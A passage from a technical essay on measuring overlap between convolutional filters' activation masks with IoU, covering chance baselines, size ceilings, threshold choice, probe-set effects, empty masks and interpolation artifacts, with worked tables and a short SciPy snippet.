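|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

An IoU of 0.10 is about 40 times the value expected by chance when the masks each cover 0.5% of positions, but slightly below chance when they each cover 20%. IoU values for filters thresholded at such different levels can't be compared directly.

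This derivation divides the expected intersection by the expected union, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that the formula is still exact if all cells are independent. A cell that belongs to at least one mask then has probability *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*) of belonging to both, however many such cells there are, so the expected IoU is the same number. The paper defines the score for two empty masks as this chance value.

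The same baseline appears elsewhere in different notation. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) gives it as 1/(2*S* − 1) for random masks that each cover a fraction 1/*S* of the positions, which closely matches the overlaps it measures. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) derives a baseline for sets of a language model's parameters after removing one random set from another. Each original set covers a fraction *p*, so the remainder covers *p*(1 − *p*), and the formula uses that smaller fraction. For filters, *p* should likewise be the fraction that the finished mask covers, which may differ from the intended 0.5% if enlargement has altered the mask.

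Chance IoU is an average, so a single pair of unrelated filters may score somewhat higher or lower. With 7×7 maps on 60,000 images, there are 2.94 million cells, and a 0.5% mask contains 14,700 of them. If every cell were a separate draw, two independent masks would share about 74 cells, give or take 9, while an IoU of only 0.01 requires 291. But neighbouring cells in a photograph tend to be active together, so the real spread is wider, and shuffling tests give a better estimate of it.

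Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the chance value from the observed one, so that a positive result means two species occur together more often than expected and a negative result means less often. They criticise earlier tests for assuming that every species is present in half of all places. Using 0.33 as the baseline for filters at every threshold would be the same mistake.

But 0.33 is the right comparison for masks that do cover about half the image. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect when someone applies a network to the wrong kind of X-ray. The method uses Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activation maps into one heat map of the areas that influenced the network's answer. It thresholds each heat map at its median and compares the result with a reference map. The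 mean IoU was 0.456 for networks trained on the right kind of X-ray and 0.317 for networks trained on another kind.

The score of 0.317 is close to what two unrelated half-image masks would get, so it is not evidence of partial agreement. The ordinary correlation between the uncut heat maps supports this reading, with a mean of −0.02 for the wrong networks and 0.40 for the right ones. The baseline of 0.33 is only approximate, because some of the masks probably covered less than half the image. Some comparisons had an IoU of 0, which two masks of exactly half the image can get only if they are perfect complements. A median cut can produce a smaller mask if more than half of the heat map is zero.

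### The ceiling that size sets

Chance gives a floor of sorts, and the sizes of the masks give a ceiling. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller mask, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\text{size of the smaller mask}}{\text{size of the larger mask}}$$

A mask that covers 0.5% of the cells can score at most 0.10 against a region that covers 5%, even if it lies entirely inside that region.

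Network Dissection uses a cut-off of 0.04. If a label covers 5% of the cells, a filter with a 0.5% mask reaches that cut-off when 42% of its mask falls inside the labelled region, compared with the roughly 5% that would fall there for an unrelated filter.

When two filters each cover 0.5% of the cells, the highest possible score is 1, and a score of 0.04 means that each filter shares only 7.7% of its cells with the other. This is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so the filters probably have something in common, but it is too little to call them duplicates. Network Dissection's score cut-off is therefore unsuitable here, even if a researcher uses its activation threshold. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, lists 0.5 as a common cut-off in object detection. That cut-off doesn't solve the problem either, because in object detection both regions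 are meant to outline the same complete object, so their sizes tend to be similar.

When one mask lies inside the other, the IoU equals its ceiling, *r*, the smaller mask's size divided by the larger's. Dice also depends only on the two sizes in this case. *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for evaluating anomaly detection in brain scans, shows that Dice for nested masks is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). A low score on either measure could therefore come from a filter for eyes whose region lies inside that of a filter for whole faces, or from two filters whose regions are similar in size but barely overlap.

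The coverage ratio distinguishes these cases by dividing the intersection by the size of one mask, so each pair has two values. *Explainability in AI Based Applications* (2024) reports it alongside IoU because masks can differ greatly in size. In the nested example with masks of 0.5% and 5%, the larger mask covers 100% of the smaller, and the smaller covers 10% of the larger. The matrix product already contains the entries needed to compute both values, as $B_{ij}/B_{ii}$ and $B_{ij}/B_{jj}$.

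### How much two equal masks share

If every filter in a layer lets through the same share of its values, all the masks have the same total size apart from ties. The IoU then has a simple interpretation through the Dice score. The sum of the two sizes, which is the denominator of Dice, equals the union plus the intersection, because adding the sizes counts the shared cells twice. Writing *J* for the IoU and dividing the top and bottom of the Dice formula by the union gives

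$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2J}{1 + J} \qquad\text{and, in reverse,}\qquad J = \frac{\mathrm{Dice}}{2 - \mathrm{Dice}}$$

For masks of equal size, Dice is simply the fraction of each mask that lies inside the other. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* takes advantage of this by cutting every attention map to the same 5% of the image. An IoU of 1/3 between equal masks means that they share half of their cells:

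| IoU | Share of each mask inside the other |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 18% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 95% |

IoU is the lower of the two numbers except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, and people may underestimate the agreement it represents. In *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) illustrate several scores with microscope images of rat liver. They computed heat maps for overlapping tiles and compared each pair of maps in the area the tiles shared. Pairs with an IoU of about 0.7 looked almost identical. At 0.4 to 0.5, which was about average, both maps highlighted nearly the same areas but with different borders. At 0.2, one map missed some areas that the other contained. Even 0.2 was well above the IoU expected by chance, which their formula puts at 0.05 for the higher of their two thresholds.

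The conversion between IoU and Dice holds for a single pair of masks or for pooled totals, but not for averages of per-image scores. In the X-ray study by Halimi Milani and colleagues, the mean IoU of 0.456 would convert to a Dice of 0.626, but the reported mean Dice is 0.612. For the wrong networks, the conversion gives 0.481 and the reported mean is 0.452. The formula for converting IoU to Dice is concave, so converting the mean IoU never gives a lower number than the mean Dice. Comparing a mean IoU in one paper with a mean Dice in another would require the scores for the individual images.

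### Overlap that comes from the probe set

Even an IoU far above chance may reflect the choice of images more than the similarity of the filters. For example, one filter might respond to the colour green and another to the texture of grass. On photographs of summer lawns, where the two features nearly always occur together, each filter might be active in 1,000 cells and share 950 of them, for an IoU of 950/1,050 = 0.90. Now suppose we add pictures of green walls, where only the first filter is active, in 600 cells, and of dry grass, where only the second is active, in 400 cells. With the same filters and thresholds, the IoU falls to 950/2,050 = 0.46.

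Ordinary photographs contain many such regularities. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* reviews evidence that objects appear in predictable combinations and positions, with airplanes in the sky and pedestrians on the ground. Photographers also tend to put their subject near the centre, so filters for two different subjects may both be active there.

IoU gives some protection, because two features have to occupy the same cells, not just the same picture. An experiment in *Net2Vec* suggests how much location can matter. For each concept, *Net2Vec* learned one set of filter weights for marking the concept's location and another for detecting its presence anywhere in the picture, then looked for concepts with similar weights. With the location weights, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", which look similar. With the presence weights, the closest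 were "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same pictures as dogs. The separation wasn't clean, since "muzzle" also came third with the location weights, nearly level with "horse".

Coarser activation maps make it harder to distinguish filters that detect different parts of the same object. If a dog is small in the picture, its eyes and nose can fall into the same cell of a 7×7 map, so an eye filter and a nose filter may have nearly identical masks. In close-ups, the same two filters would be active in different cells. A probe set for comparing filters should therefore show objects at several sizes and in unusual combinations.

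The choice of images can also make the relationship between two filters look more symmetric than it is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* selects a separate set of reference images for each filter, computes the cosine similarity of the pair on both sets, and averages the two results. Suppose filter A responds to dogs' eyes and filter B to the eyes of any animal. Their similarity would be high on A's images but lower on B's, which include cats and people. The same would be true of IoU. The average is convenient for grouping filters, but the two separate scores would show that B responds to more things than A.

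The probe set may not contain what a filter responds to. A threshold at the top 0.5% always lets some values through, so the filter still gets a mask, which marks the regions with the highest activations even if they are weak. On photographs of city streets, a filter for coral and a filter for feathers might both mark the same patches of foliage, or two nearly identical coral filters might mark different ones. Comparing filters directly removes the dependence on labels that Bau and colleagues warn about, but the images still need to include something that activates each filter strongly.

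## Choosing the activation threshold

A filter's mask depends on the threshold applied to its activation map, and changing that threshold can turn a clear match between two filters into a weak one. Most of the evidence on choosing a threshold comes from studies that match filters with labels. These studies are easy to misread because they use "threshold" for two separate numbers.

The activation threshold determines which cells enter a mask. In Network Dissection, it keeps the top 0.5% of a filter's values. The score cut-off, 0.04 in Network Dissection, determines which scores count as a match. Bau and colleagues described their qualitative results as insensitive to the IoU threshold, by which they meant the score cut-off, not the activation threshold. Changing the activation threshold does change the labels. Looser thresholds shift them towards colours and textures, and Zhou and colleagues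 found that a tighter one identified fewer objects.

The activation threshold and the IoU cut-off also affect each other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best example filters in Network Dissection reach an IoU of only about 0.30. These scores are low partly because the activation threshold produces a small mask, which can cover only a fraction of a large region. When Bau and colleagues moved to the top 1% in 2020 but kept the same cut-off, they made it easier to reach. For a label covering 5% of the cells, a filter could then pass with 23% of its mask inside the label, down from 42%.

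### One value for every filter

The simplest rule is to use the same threshold, say 1.0, for every filter. The size of each mask then reflects how often the filter responds strongly, so a filter that detects something rare gets a small mask.

The scale of a filter's values is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network because the next layer can compensate for it. Rescaling a filter can therefore change its mask at a fixed threshold such as 1.0, even though the filter's role in the network stays the same. Zero is the only fixed threshold that avoids this, because rescaling doesn't change which values are positive. But a threshold of zero usually keeps far more values than the 0.5% kept in Network Dissection.

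Setting the threshold at a percentage of each filter's highest activation also avoids the scale problem. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) does this with thresholds at 0, 20, 40 and 60% of the maximum. But the maximum comes from a single activation. If one odd image doubles it, the 40% threshold rises to 80% of the old maximum. A quantile would barely move, because the image adds only a few cells to a collection of millions.

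### A quantile for each filter

Network Dissection sets each filter's threshold so that the same share of its values passes. This helps when comparing filters because rescaling a filter doesn't change its mask, and all the masks are the same size. With masks of equal size, every pair could in principle reach an IoU of 1, and the IoU expected by chance is the same for every pair.

The cost is that the rule forces a common feature and a rare one into the same area. Suppose that sky covers 5% of all cells in a probe set and traffic lights cover 0.05%. Two filters respond more strongly to sky than to anything else, but they rank the sky cells in unrelated orders. Two other filters respond most strongly to traffic lights and are unrelated everywhere else. The expected scores at three thresholds are:

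| Share of cells in each mask | Two sky filters | Two traffic-light filters | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.026 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05% | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.00025 |

At 0.5%, both pairs score 0.05. The sky masks are too small, since each covers only a tenth of the sky and the two cover different tenths. The traffic-light masks are too large. Each covers every traffic light, but the lights fill only a tenth of the mask, and the rest is other things the filter responds to. The sky filters' match would show at a looser threshold and the traffic-light filters' match at a tighter one, so no single quantile works for both pairs.

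### Fitting the threshold to a concept

One alternative is to let the data pick the threshold. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images, in this case of rooms and churches. They ran a segmentation model on the generated images to mark the objects, then compared those regions with the masks of the network's filters. Each combination of a filter *u* and a concept *c* got its own threshold:

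$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_t;\, L_c)}{H(M_t,\, L_c)}$$

Here $M_t$ is the mask that threshold *t* produces and $L_c$ is the region labelled with the concept. For a randomly chosen pixel, one can ask whether it lies in the mask and whether it lies in the label. The joint entropy *H* measures the uncertainty about the two answers together, in bits. The mutual information *I* measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

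$$I(M;L) = H(M) + H(L) - H(M,L)$$

The ratio is 0 if the mask and the label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Like IoU, it divides the shared part by the total, but it measures information instead of area.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 pixels, 100 of which carry the label:

| Threshold | Mask | Shared | IoU | *I* | *H* | *I/H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.541 | 0.13 |
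| Medium | 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.258 | 0.680 | 0.38 |
| Low | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.144 | 1.295 | 0.11 |

The medium threshold scores best on both measures. The measures rank the other two thresholds differently because *I/H* takes account of pixels outside both regions and IoU does not. For the same reason, a mask that covers everything except the label has a perfect *I/H* of 1 but an IoU of 0, so *I/H* can't replace IoU as the final score.

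Bau and colleagues used *I/H* only to set the threshold, on a separate set of images, and then reported the IoU. One filter in a network that generates dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room network matched sofas with 0.29. These scores are high by the standards of Network Dissection, but they don't show that generating networks have cleaner filters than classifying ones. A fitted threshold lets the mask grow to roughly the size of the object, which removes the limit that a 0.5% mask places on the IoU.

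When two filters are compared, neither region is fixed, so fitting would mean searching over both thresholds at once. Each filter would then have a different mask for every partner. The triangle inequality would no longer hold across pairs, a single matrix product could no longer compute the overlaps for the whole layer, and each pair would need its own chance IoU. The search would also tend to find thresholds that inflate the IoU of unrelated filters, so the final score would have to be computed on images not used in the search. A quantile therefore seems the better default for comparing many filters, while fitting seems more useful for examining a few pairs closely.

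### Several ranges instead of one cut

A single threshold treats all values below it alike, whether they are moderately high or zero. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) introduced an alternative that divides a filter's non-zero values into five ranges and finds a logical formula for each. The 2025 open-vocabulary study later adopted this method.

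K-means clustering sets the boundaries. It places five centres among the activation values, assigns each value to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value in its group. La Rosa and colleagues preferred this to equal slices because a slice boundary can fall among one concept's values and split its region between two masks. They chose five groups because further groups mostly repeated the same labels.

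These ranges can reveal behaviour that a single threshold misses. One filter in La Rosa and colleagues' ResNet-18 responded to streets in every range, in more specific settings as its values rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When they inspected 128 filters by hand, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across all five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the top values. La Rosa and colleagues warn that this judgement is subjective. The test is also stricter, since all five labels have to be related for a filter to pass.

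Comparing two filters by activation range is awkward. There are 25 combinations of ranges to consider, and the masks for the lower ranges often form rings around the object that the higher values mark. After a small shift, two rings may not overlap even if both filters respond to the same object. Keeping all activations above each of several thresholds avoids this problem, because the mask for a lower threshold contains the masks for all higher ones.

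### How much the threshold changes the score

A calculation with idealised filters shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the values of two filters both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a correlation of *r*. At the median, each mask covers half the cells, and the share of cells in both masks is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.398. The union is then 1 − 0.398 = 0.602, so the IoU is 0.66. Other thresholds need numerical integration, which takes a few lines of Python with the SciPy library:

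```
from scipy.stats import norm, multivariate_normal

def iou(share, r):
    t = norm.ppf(1 - share)              # threshold that lets this share through
    both = multivariate_normal([0, 0], [[1, r], [r, 1]]).cdf([-t, -t])
    return both / (2 * share - both)
```

The function uses the lower tail, which has the same probability as the upper one because the distribution is symmetric. It gives:

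| Share of cells in each mask | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.026 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Within each column, the relationship between the filters is the same in every row, but the overlap changes with the threshold. For a pair with a correlation of 0.8, the filters share 80% of each mask when the threshold is the median activation, but only 34% when it keeps the top 0.5% of activations.

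To see why, write filter B's value as a part it shares with filter A plus a part of its own:

$$B = rA + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Z$$

where *Z* is independent of *A*. The top 0.5% begins 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. If A only just reaches that level and *r* is 0.8, then B is on average at 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06. It needs another 0.52 from its own part, which has a standard deviation of 0.6, and this happens only about 20% of the time. At the median, a cell where A only just passes has an even chance of passing for B. The higher the threshold, the larger the shortfall that B's own part has to cover, while the spread of that part stays the same. For any correlation below 1, the share of each mask inside the other therefore falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

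Whether agreement weakens at higher thresholds depends on how one corrects for chance. With a correlation of 0.8, subtracting chance IoU from observed IoU gives 0.33 at the median and 0.20 at the top 0.5%, which looks like a decline. Dividing by chance IoU instead gives 2 and about 80, which looks like an increase. Both calculations are correct, so it seems best to report the observed and chance scores side by side and let readers compare them.

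Real activations aren't normally distributed. After ReLU, many values are exactly zero, and the positive ones can include rare, very high peaks. If two filters respond to the same rare thing, these peaks coincide and the score can increase with the threshold, as it does for the traffic-light filters above. The normal calculation is best used as a reference case for filters that are equally related at all activation strengths. If a real pair scores 0.66 at the median and 0.60 at the top 0.5%, their peaks coincide far more than the normal calculation predicts.

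### What the lower values contain

The choice between a tight threshold and a loose one depends on whether a filter's weaker responses mean anything. Most of the evidence comes from La Rosa and colleagues, who took 100 random filters and labelled each one using the top 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of its values. As the threshold fell, the share of colour labels rose and the share of object labels dropped, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier findings.

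Some of this shift is probably arithmetic. If an object covers 0.2% of all cells and the mask covers 50%, their IoU can't exceed 0.004, so a widespread colour will almost certainly score higher. La Rosa and colleagues argue that size isn't a sufficient explanation, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. This isn't fully convincing, since pooled IoU depends on total area over all images, and a colour appears in far more images than most objects do. Their other comparison is more convincing. When they built masks of similar size from the lowest non-zero values, the mix of labels was different, so the strength of the response seems to matter as well as mask size.

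Many of the labels that the weaker ranges received were unions of colours or very general concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recurred across filters. When run on untrained networks, whose filters haven't learned anything, the method gave every range labels of this sort. These are the default labels that the search returns when activations are random, so a trained filter that gets one in some range probably isn't responding to anything specific there.

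The next table shows how often this happened in a ResNet-18, which uses ReLU, and in a DenseNet-161 whose values were taken without ReLU. It also gives the average IoU in the ResNet and the share of predictions that changed when the values in a range were blanked out.

| Range | Default labels, ResNet-18 | Default labels, DenseNet-161 | Average IoU, ResNet-18 | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
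| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% | 0.27 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% | 0.15 | 12.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% | 0.12 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 0.10 | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% | 0.09 | 13.8% |

In the ResNet, the activation range with the highest IoU is also the one where 93% of the labels are defaults. Loosening the threshold to get a higher score would therefore move a researcher towards the least specific responses. The scores La Rosa and Gilpin reported in 2025 follow the same trend.

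The DenseNet results suggest that default labels depend more on an activation being close to zero than on it being low. Without ReLU, values near zero fall in the middle range, where 95% of the labels are defaults, while the most negative values get specific labels about as often as the highest ones. Anyone comparing filters on pre-ReLU maps may therefore want a second mask for strongly negative cells, which an ordinary threshold discards.

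The last column of the table shows that weaker values affect the network's predictions. Blanking out any of the upper four ranges changed 12 to 14% of predictions, and blanking out the lowest range changed nearly 10%. However, blanking out only the top 0.5% of values changed 12.9%. The lower ranges presumably contain many more values, so each top value probably affects predictions much more than a weaker one.

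Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured something similar image by image. They switched off the filters of a ResNet-50 one at a time, by setting their activations to zero, and recorded how the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are) changed on each image. They then ranked the images by the filter's average activation and added up the size of the changes, starting from the top:

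| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last block of layers | All filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the last block, the top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect, compared with 10% if all images mattered equally. Strong responses therefore matter more than average, but most of the effect still comes from the other 90% of images. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that explaining only the top activations isn't enough. One of their filters responds to snow and skiing at high values and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A second filter that responded only to snow might match it well at the top 0.5% but poorly at the top 10%.

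This isn't a direct test of Network Dissection's threshold, which selects cells rather than images. An image with a small, intense response in one corner has a low average, so it could rank far down the list even though the cells in that corner would easily pass a 0.5% threshold. The method also counts every change as positive, whether it helped or hurt the prediction, so small random changes add up and may make the effect look more evenly spread than it is.

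### The case for looking only at the top

There is still a good case for a tight threshold. Weak responses are often poor evidence that a particular thing is present. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* shows this for 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier. These neurons are not convolutional filters, and each produces a single number per image. The study gave the neurons concept labels and then counted how often they responded to images from a web search that did not show the labelled concept:

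| Label | Any response | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation (the strip between two carriageways) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

With a threshold of zero, the second neuron was active on 95.5% of the images that showed a central reservation and on 85.0% of those that didn't, so its activation was very weak evidence that an image showed one. On a separate collection of labelled scene photographs, the rates of false activation were sometimes quite different (40.1% for "buffet" and 44.9% for "central reservation" with a threshold of zero), but they also dropped steeply as the threshold rose. A higher threshold presumably misses more images that do show the concept, so these results are more a reason to avoid very loose thresholds than a reason to choose the tightest one.

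The same study makes it possible to check the effect of the threshold on a pair of real neurons. Neurons 54 and 63 both have the label "skyscraper", and the study reports how often each of them, and both together, responded to images without skyscrapers. Treating each image as one cell gives these scores:

| Threshold | IoU over images | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Any response | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 20% of maximum | 0.13 | 0.13 |
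| 40% of maximum | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 60% of maximum | 0.023 | 0.005 |

The highest score, 0.44, is almost exactly what two unrelated neurons would get. The lowest, 0.023, is about four times the chance value and is the table's best evidence that the neurons have something in common. These figures are rough. On images that show skyscrapers, the reported rate for the pair is higher than the rate for neuron 63 alone, which is impossible if both rates come from the same images. The last row also relies on the fewer than one in 2,000 images that activate both neurons. Still, it shows the main advantage of a tight threshold, which is that unrelated responses rarely overlap, so even a modest score can be informative.

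The evidence supports starting with the top values and distrusting overlap near zero, at least in ReLU networks, but it doesn't support 0.5% in particular. The middle ranges in the ResNet almost never received default labels, and blanking them out changed about as many predictions as blanking out the top.

### Reporting a range of thresholds

A sensible practice is to compute the IoU at several thresholds and report each score beside its chance value. Shares of 20, 5, 1 and 0.5% cover most of the range discussed in the literature. This adds little computation, since the same two runs through the images can produce all four masks. A filter that is zero almost everywhere can't fill a 20% mask with positive values, so its chance value has to be based on the smaller share its mask covers.

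Here is how the report might look for three of the idealised pairs from this section:

| Pair | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Two sky filters | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Two traffic-light filters | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Chance IoU | 0.11 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The correlated pair stays well above chance at every threshold and declines smoothly. A sharp peak, like the one for the sky filters at 5%, suggests that both filters respond to the same feature and that this feature covers about that share of the cells. The traffic-light filters look unrelated at 20% and nearly so at 5%, but they score about 6 times chance at 1% and about 22 times chance at 0.5%. When the ratio is still climbing at the tightest threshold, an even tighter one is worth trying if enough cells remain to count.

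Some tasks, such as ranking every pair of filters in a layer, need a single overlap score for each pair. The researcher should then fix the threshold before looking at the scores and check whether the top pairs stay near the top at a threshold several times looser or tighter.

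## Small regions, coarse maps and empty masks

A tight threshold makes chance overlap rare, but on a coarse activation map it leaves very few cells to compare. The average number of active cells per image is the number of cells in the map multiplied by the share that passes:

| Share of cells kept | 13×13 map | 7×7 map |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.8 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.5% | 0.85 | 0.25 |

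If active cells were scattered independently at 0.5%, 43% of the 13×13 masks and 78% of the 7×7 masks would be empty. Real activations tend to cluster, which leaves even more masks empty. For example, if a filter's non-empty masks each have four cells, only 21% of images have a non-empty mask on the 13×13 map and 6% on the 7×7 map. Non-empty masks often have just one or two cells, and IoU is unreliable on regions that small.

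### A shift of one cell

Suppose two filters each mark a square *n* cells wide, and the second square sits one cell to the right of the first. They share *n*(*n* − 1) cells and together cover *n*(*n* + 1), so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

A diagonal shift costs more, because the squares then differ by a row as well as a column:

| Width of each square | Shifted sideways | Shifted diagonally |
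|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cells | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 cells | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 4 cells | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 8 cells | 0.78 | 0.62 |

With one-cell masks, the IoU on a single image is always 0 or 1, so a near miss scores 0, the same as a response on the other side of the picture.

Sometimes the shift reflects a real difference, such as one filter responding to a dog's eye and the other to its nose. But it can also be an artifact of the grid, because when a small object straddles two cells, a slight difference between otherwise similar filters can determine which cell passes the threshold.

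Poor alignment can also cause a shift when the filters come from different networks. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released for Network Dissection places cells on the picture in two ways. The version for the older Caffe library traces the receptive field through every layer, while the version for the newer PyTorch library divides the picture into equal parts. For AlexNet's conv5, tracing puts the centre of the top-left cell 17 pixels from the edge, whereas equal division would put it at about 9. Cells in that layer are 16 pixels apart, so the two methods differ by about half a cell.

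Researchers who evaluate image segmentation know this problem well, especially in medicine, where the region of interest may be a tiny lesion. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists brain lesions and cells imaged at low magnification as cases where IoU and Dice may be unsuitable. It also describes a set of four images containing three large structures and one small one, where the small one scores much lower than the others, a difference that isn't visible in the average over all four. For filters, it would help to group the images by the size of the union and report a score for each group.

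*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing such measures, suggests adding a boundary-based measure when structures are small and the reference outlines are unreliable. This seems less useful for activation maps. Boundary IoU, for instance, compares only the parts of each region near its edge. In a mask one or two cells wide, every cell is at the edge, so boundary IoU equals ordinary IoU.

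### When both masks are empty

If neither filter is active on an image, its per-image IoU is 0/0, and the researcher has to choose a convention. Take 1,000 images and two filters that are each active on 60 of them. The related pair is active together on 40 images, with an average IoU of 0.5 there. The unrelated pair is active together on only 4, with an average IoU of 0.25. The mean per-image IoU depends heavily on what happens to the images where both masks are empty:

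| Rule for two empty masks | Related pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the image | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Score it 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Score it 1 | 0.94 | 0.885 |

The related pair has 920 images on which both masks are empty, and the unrelated pair has 884. Scoring these images 1 makes both pairs look like near-duplicates, because it treats two empty masks as a perfect match. Scoring them 0 keeps the pairs far apart in relative terms but pulls both means towards zero, and adding more irrelevant pictures to the probe set would lower them further. Skipping them avoids both problems and is the best default. The number of remaining images should be reported with the mean, since a mean of 0.25 over 80 images is much weaker evidence than the same mean over 8,000.

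When thresholds are tight, Chung and colleagues' convention of assigning the chance value to two empty masks would give almost the same result as scoring them 0. Kosub's convention, which scores them 1, is the worst choice here.

Pooled IoU is undefined only if both filters have empty masks across the entire probe set. The code released by Bau and colleagues adds 10⁻²⁰ to every union to prevent division by zero, so an empty union scores 0. The four-line NumPy calculation for a whole layer omits this term and returns NaN for such a pair.

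### Enlarging before or after the threshold

Enlarging before the threshold, as Network Dissection does, makes the size of a small region depend on how far its peak exceeds the threshold. For an isolated active cell, the enlarged peak falls to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. If *t* is the threshold divided by the cell's value, the area above the threshold, measured in cells, is

$$4\,(1 - t + t \ln t)$$

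Enlarging the activation maps can determine the score for a pair of filters. Suppose filters A and B are both active in the same isolated cell, A at 4 times its threshold and B at 1.25 times. Their IoU is 1 if the regions are compared cell by cell. After enlargement, B's region of 0.09 cells lies inside A's region of 1.61 cells, so the IoU is 0.09/1.61 = 0.05.

Enlarging first can also create overlap between filters that share no active cell. If A and B are active in neighbouring cells, each at 4 times its threshold, their IoU rises from 0 to 0.11 after enlargement because the two peaks spread into the space between them. Whether enlarging removes or creates overlap depends on how far the filters' values exceed their thresholds.

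Thresholding before interpolation removes this dependence, but bilinear interpolation of a binary mask produces fractional values at the edges, which require a second threshold. A second threshold of 0.5 shrinks an isolated cell to 0.61 times its original area, while counting every positive value expands it to 4 times that area. Copying each cell into a block of pixels preserves the area exactly and needs no second threshold.

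*Net2Vec* thresholds activation maps before enlarging them when it computes scores, but enlarges them first when it displays example masks, because the result looks smoother. The displayed regions therefore differ slightly from the scored ones.

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, ran into a related problem when they trained a model to locate concepts from a layer's activations. *Net2Vec* had enlarged its model's raw output before converting it to probabilities. Rabold and colleagues enlarged the probabilities instead, arguing that the earlier method gives too much weight in training to pixels along the edge between predicted and unpredicted areas. Comparing filters has the same weakness, because interpolation only estimates the values between cells and a small region consists mostly of edge.

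### Filters that are almost always silent

After ReLU, some filters may be positive in fewer than 0.5% of all cells. The threshold for the top 0.5% is then 0, and the size of the mask depends on whether it includes values equal to the threshold.

Bau and colleagues describe the mask as the region where the activation exceeds the threshold, but their formula uses "greater than or equal to". If a filter's threshold is 0, the formula selects every cell of every image, because no value after ReLU is below 0. Two unrelated filters of this kind would have identical masks and an IoU of 1. The IoU between one of them and an ordinary filter with a 0.5% mask would be 0.005, however well their responses matched.

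The formula would also label these filters. When a mask covers everything, its IoU with a label is the label's share of the area. Broden assigns one of eleven colour names to every pixel, so the most common colour covers at least 1/11, or about 9%, of the area. That is above the 0.04 cut-off, so a filter that never responded to anything would count as a colour detector.

The released code doesn't have this fault. It uses a strict "greater than", as *Net2Vec* does, and selects only positive values. But it enlarges the map before thresholding, which spreads each positive cell's value to nearby pixels, and at a threshold of 0 all of those pixels are selected. An isolated cell becomes a square two cells wide, with four times the area. If two filters are active in neighbouring cells, their squares overlap with an IoU of 0.33.

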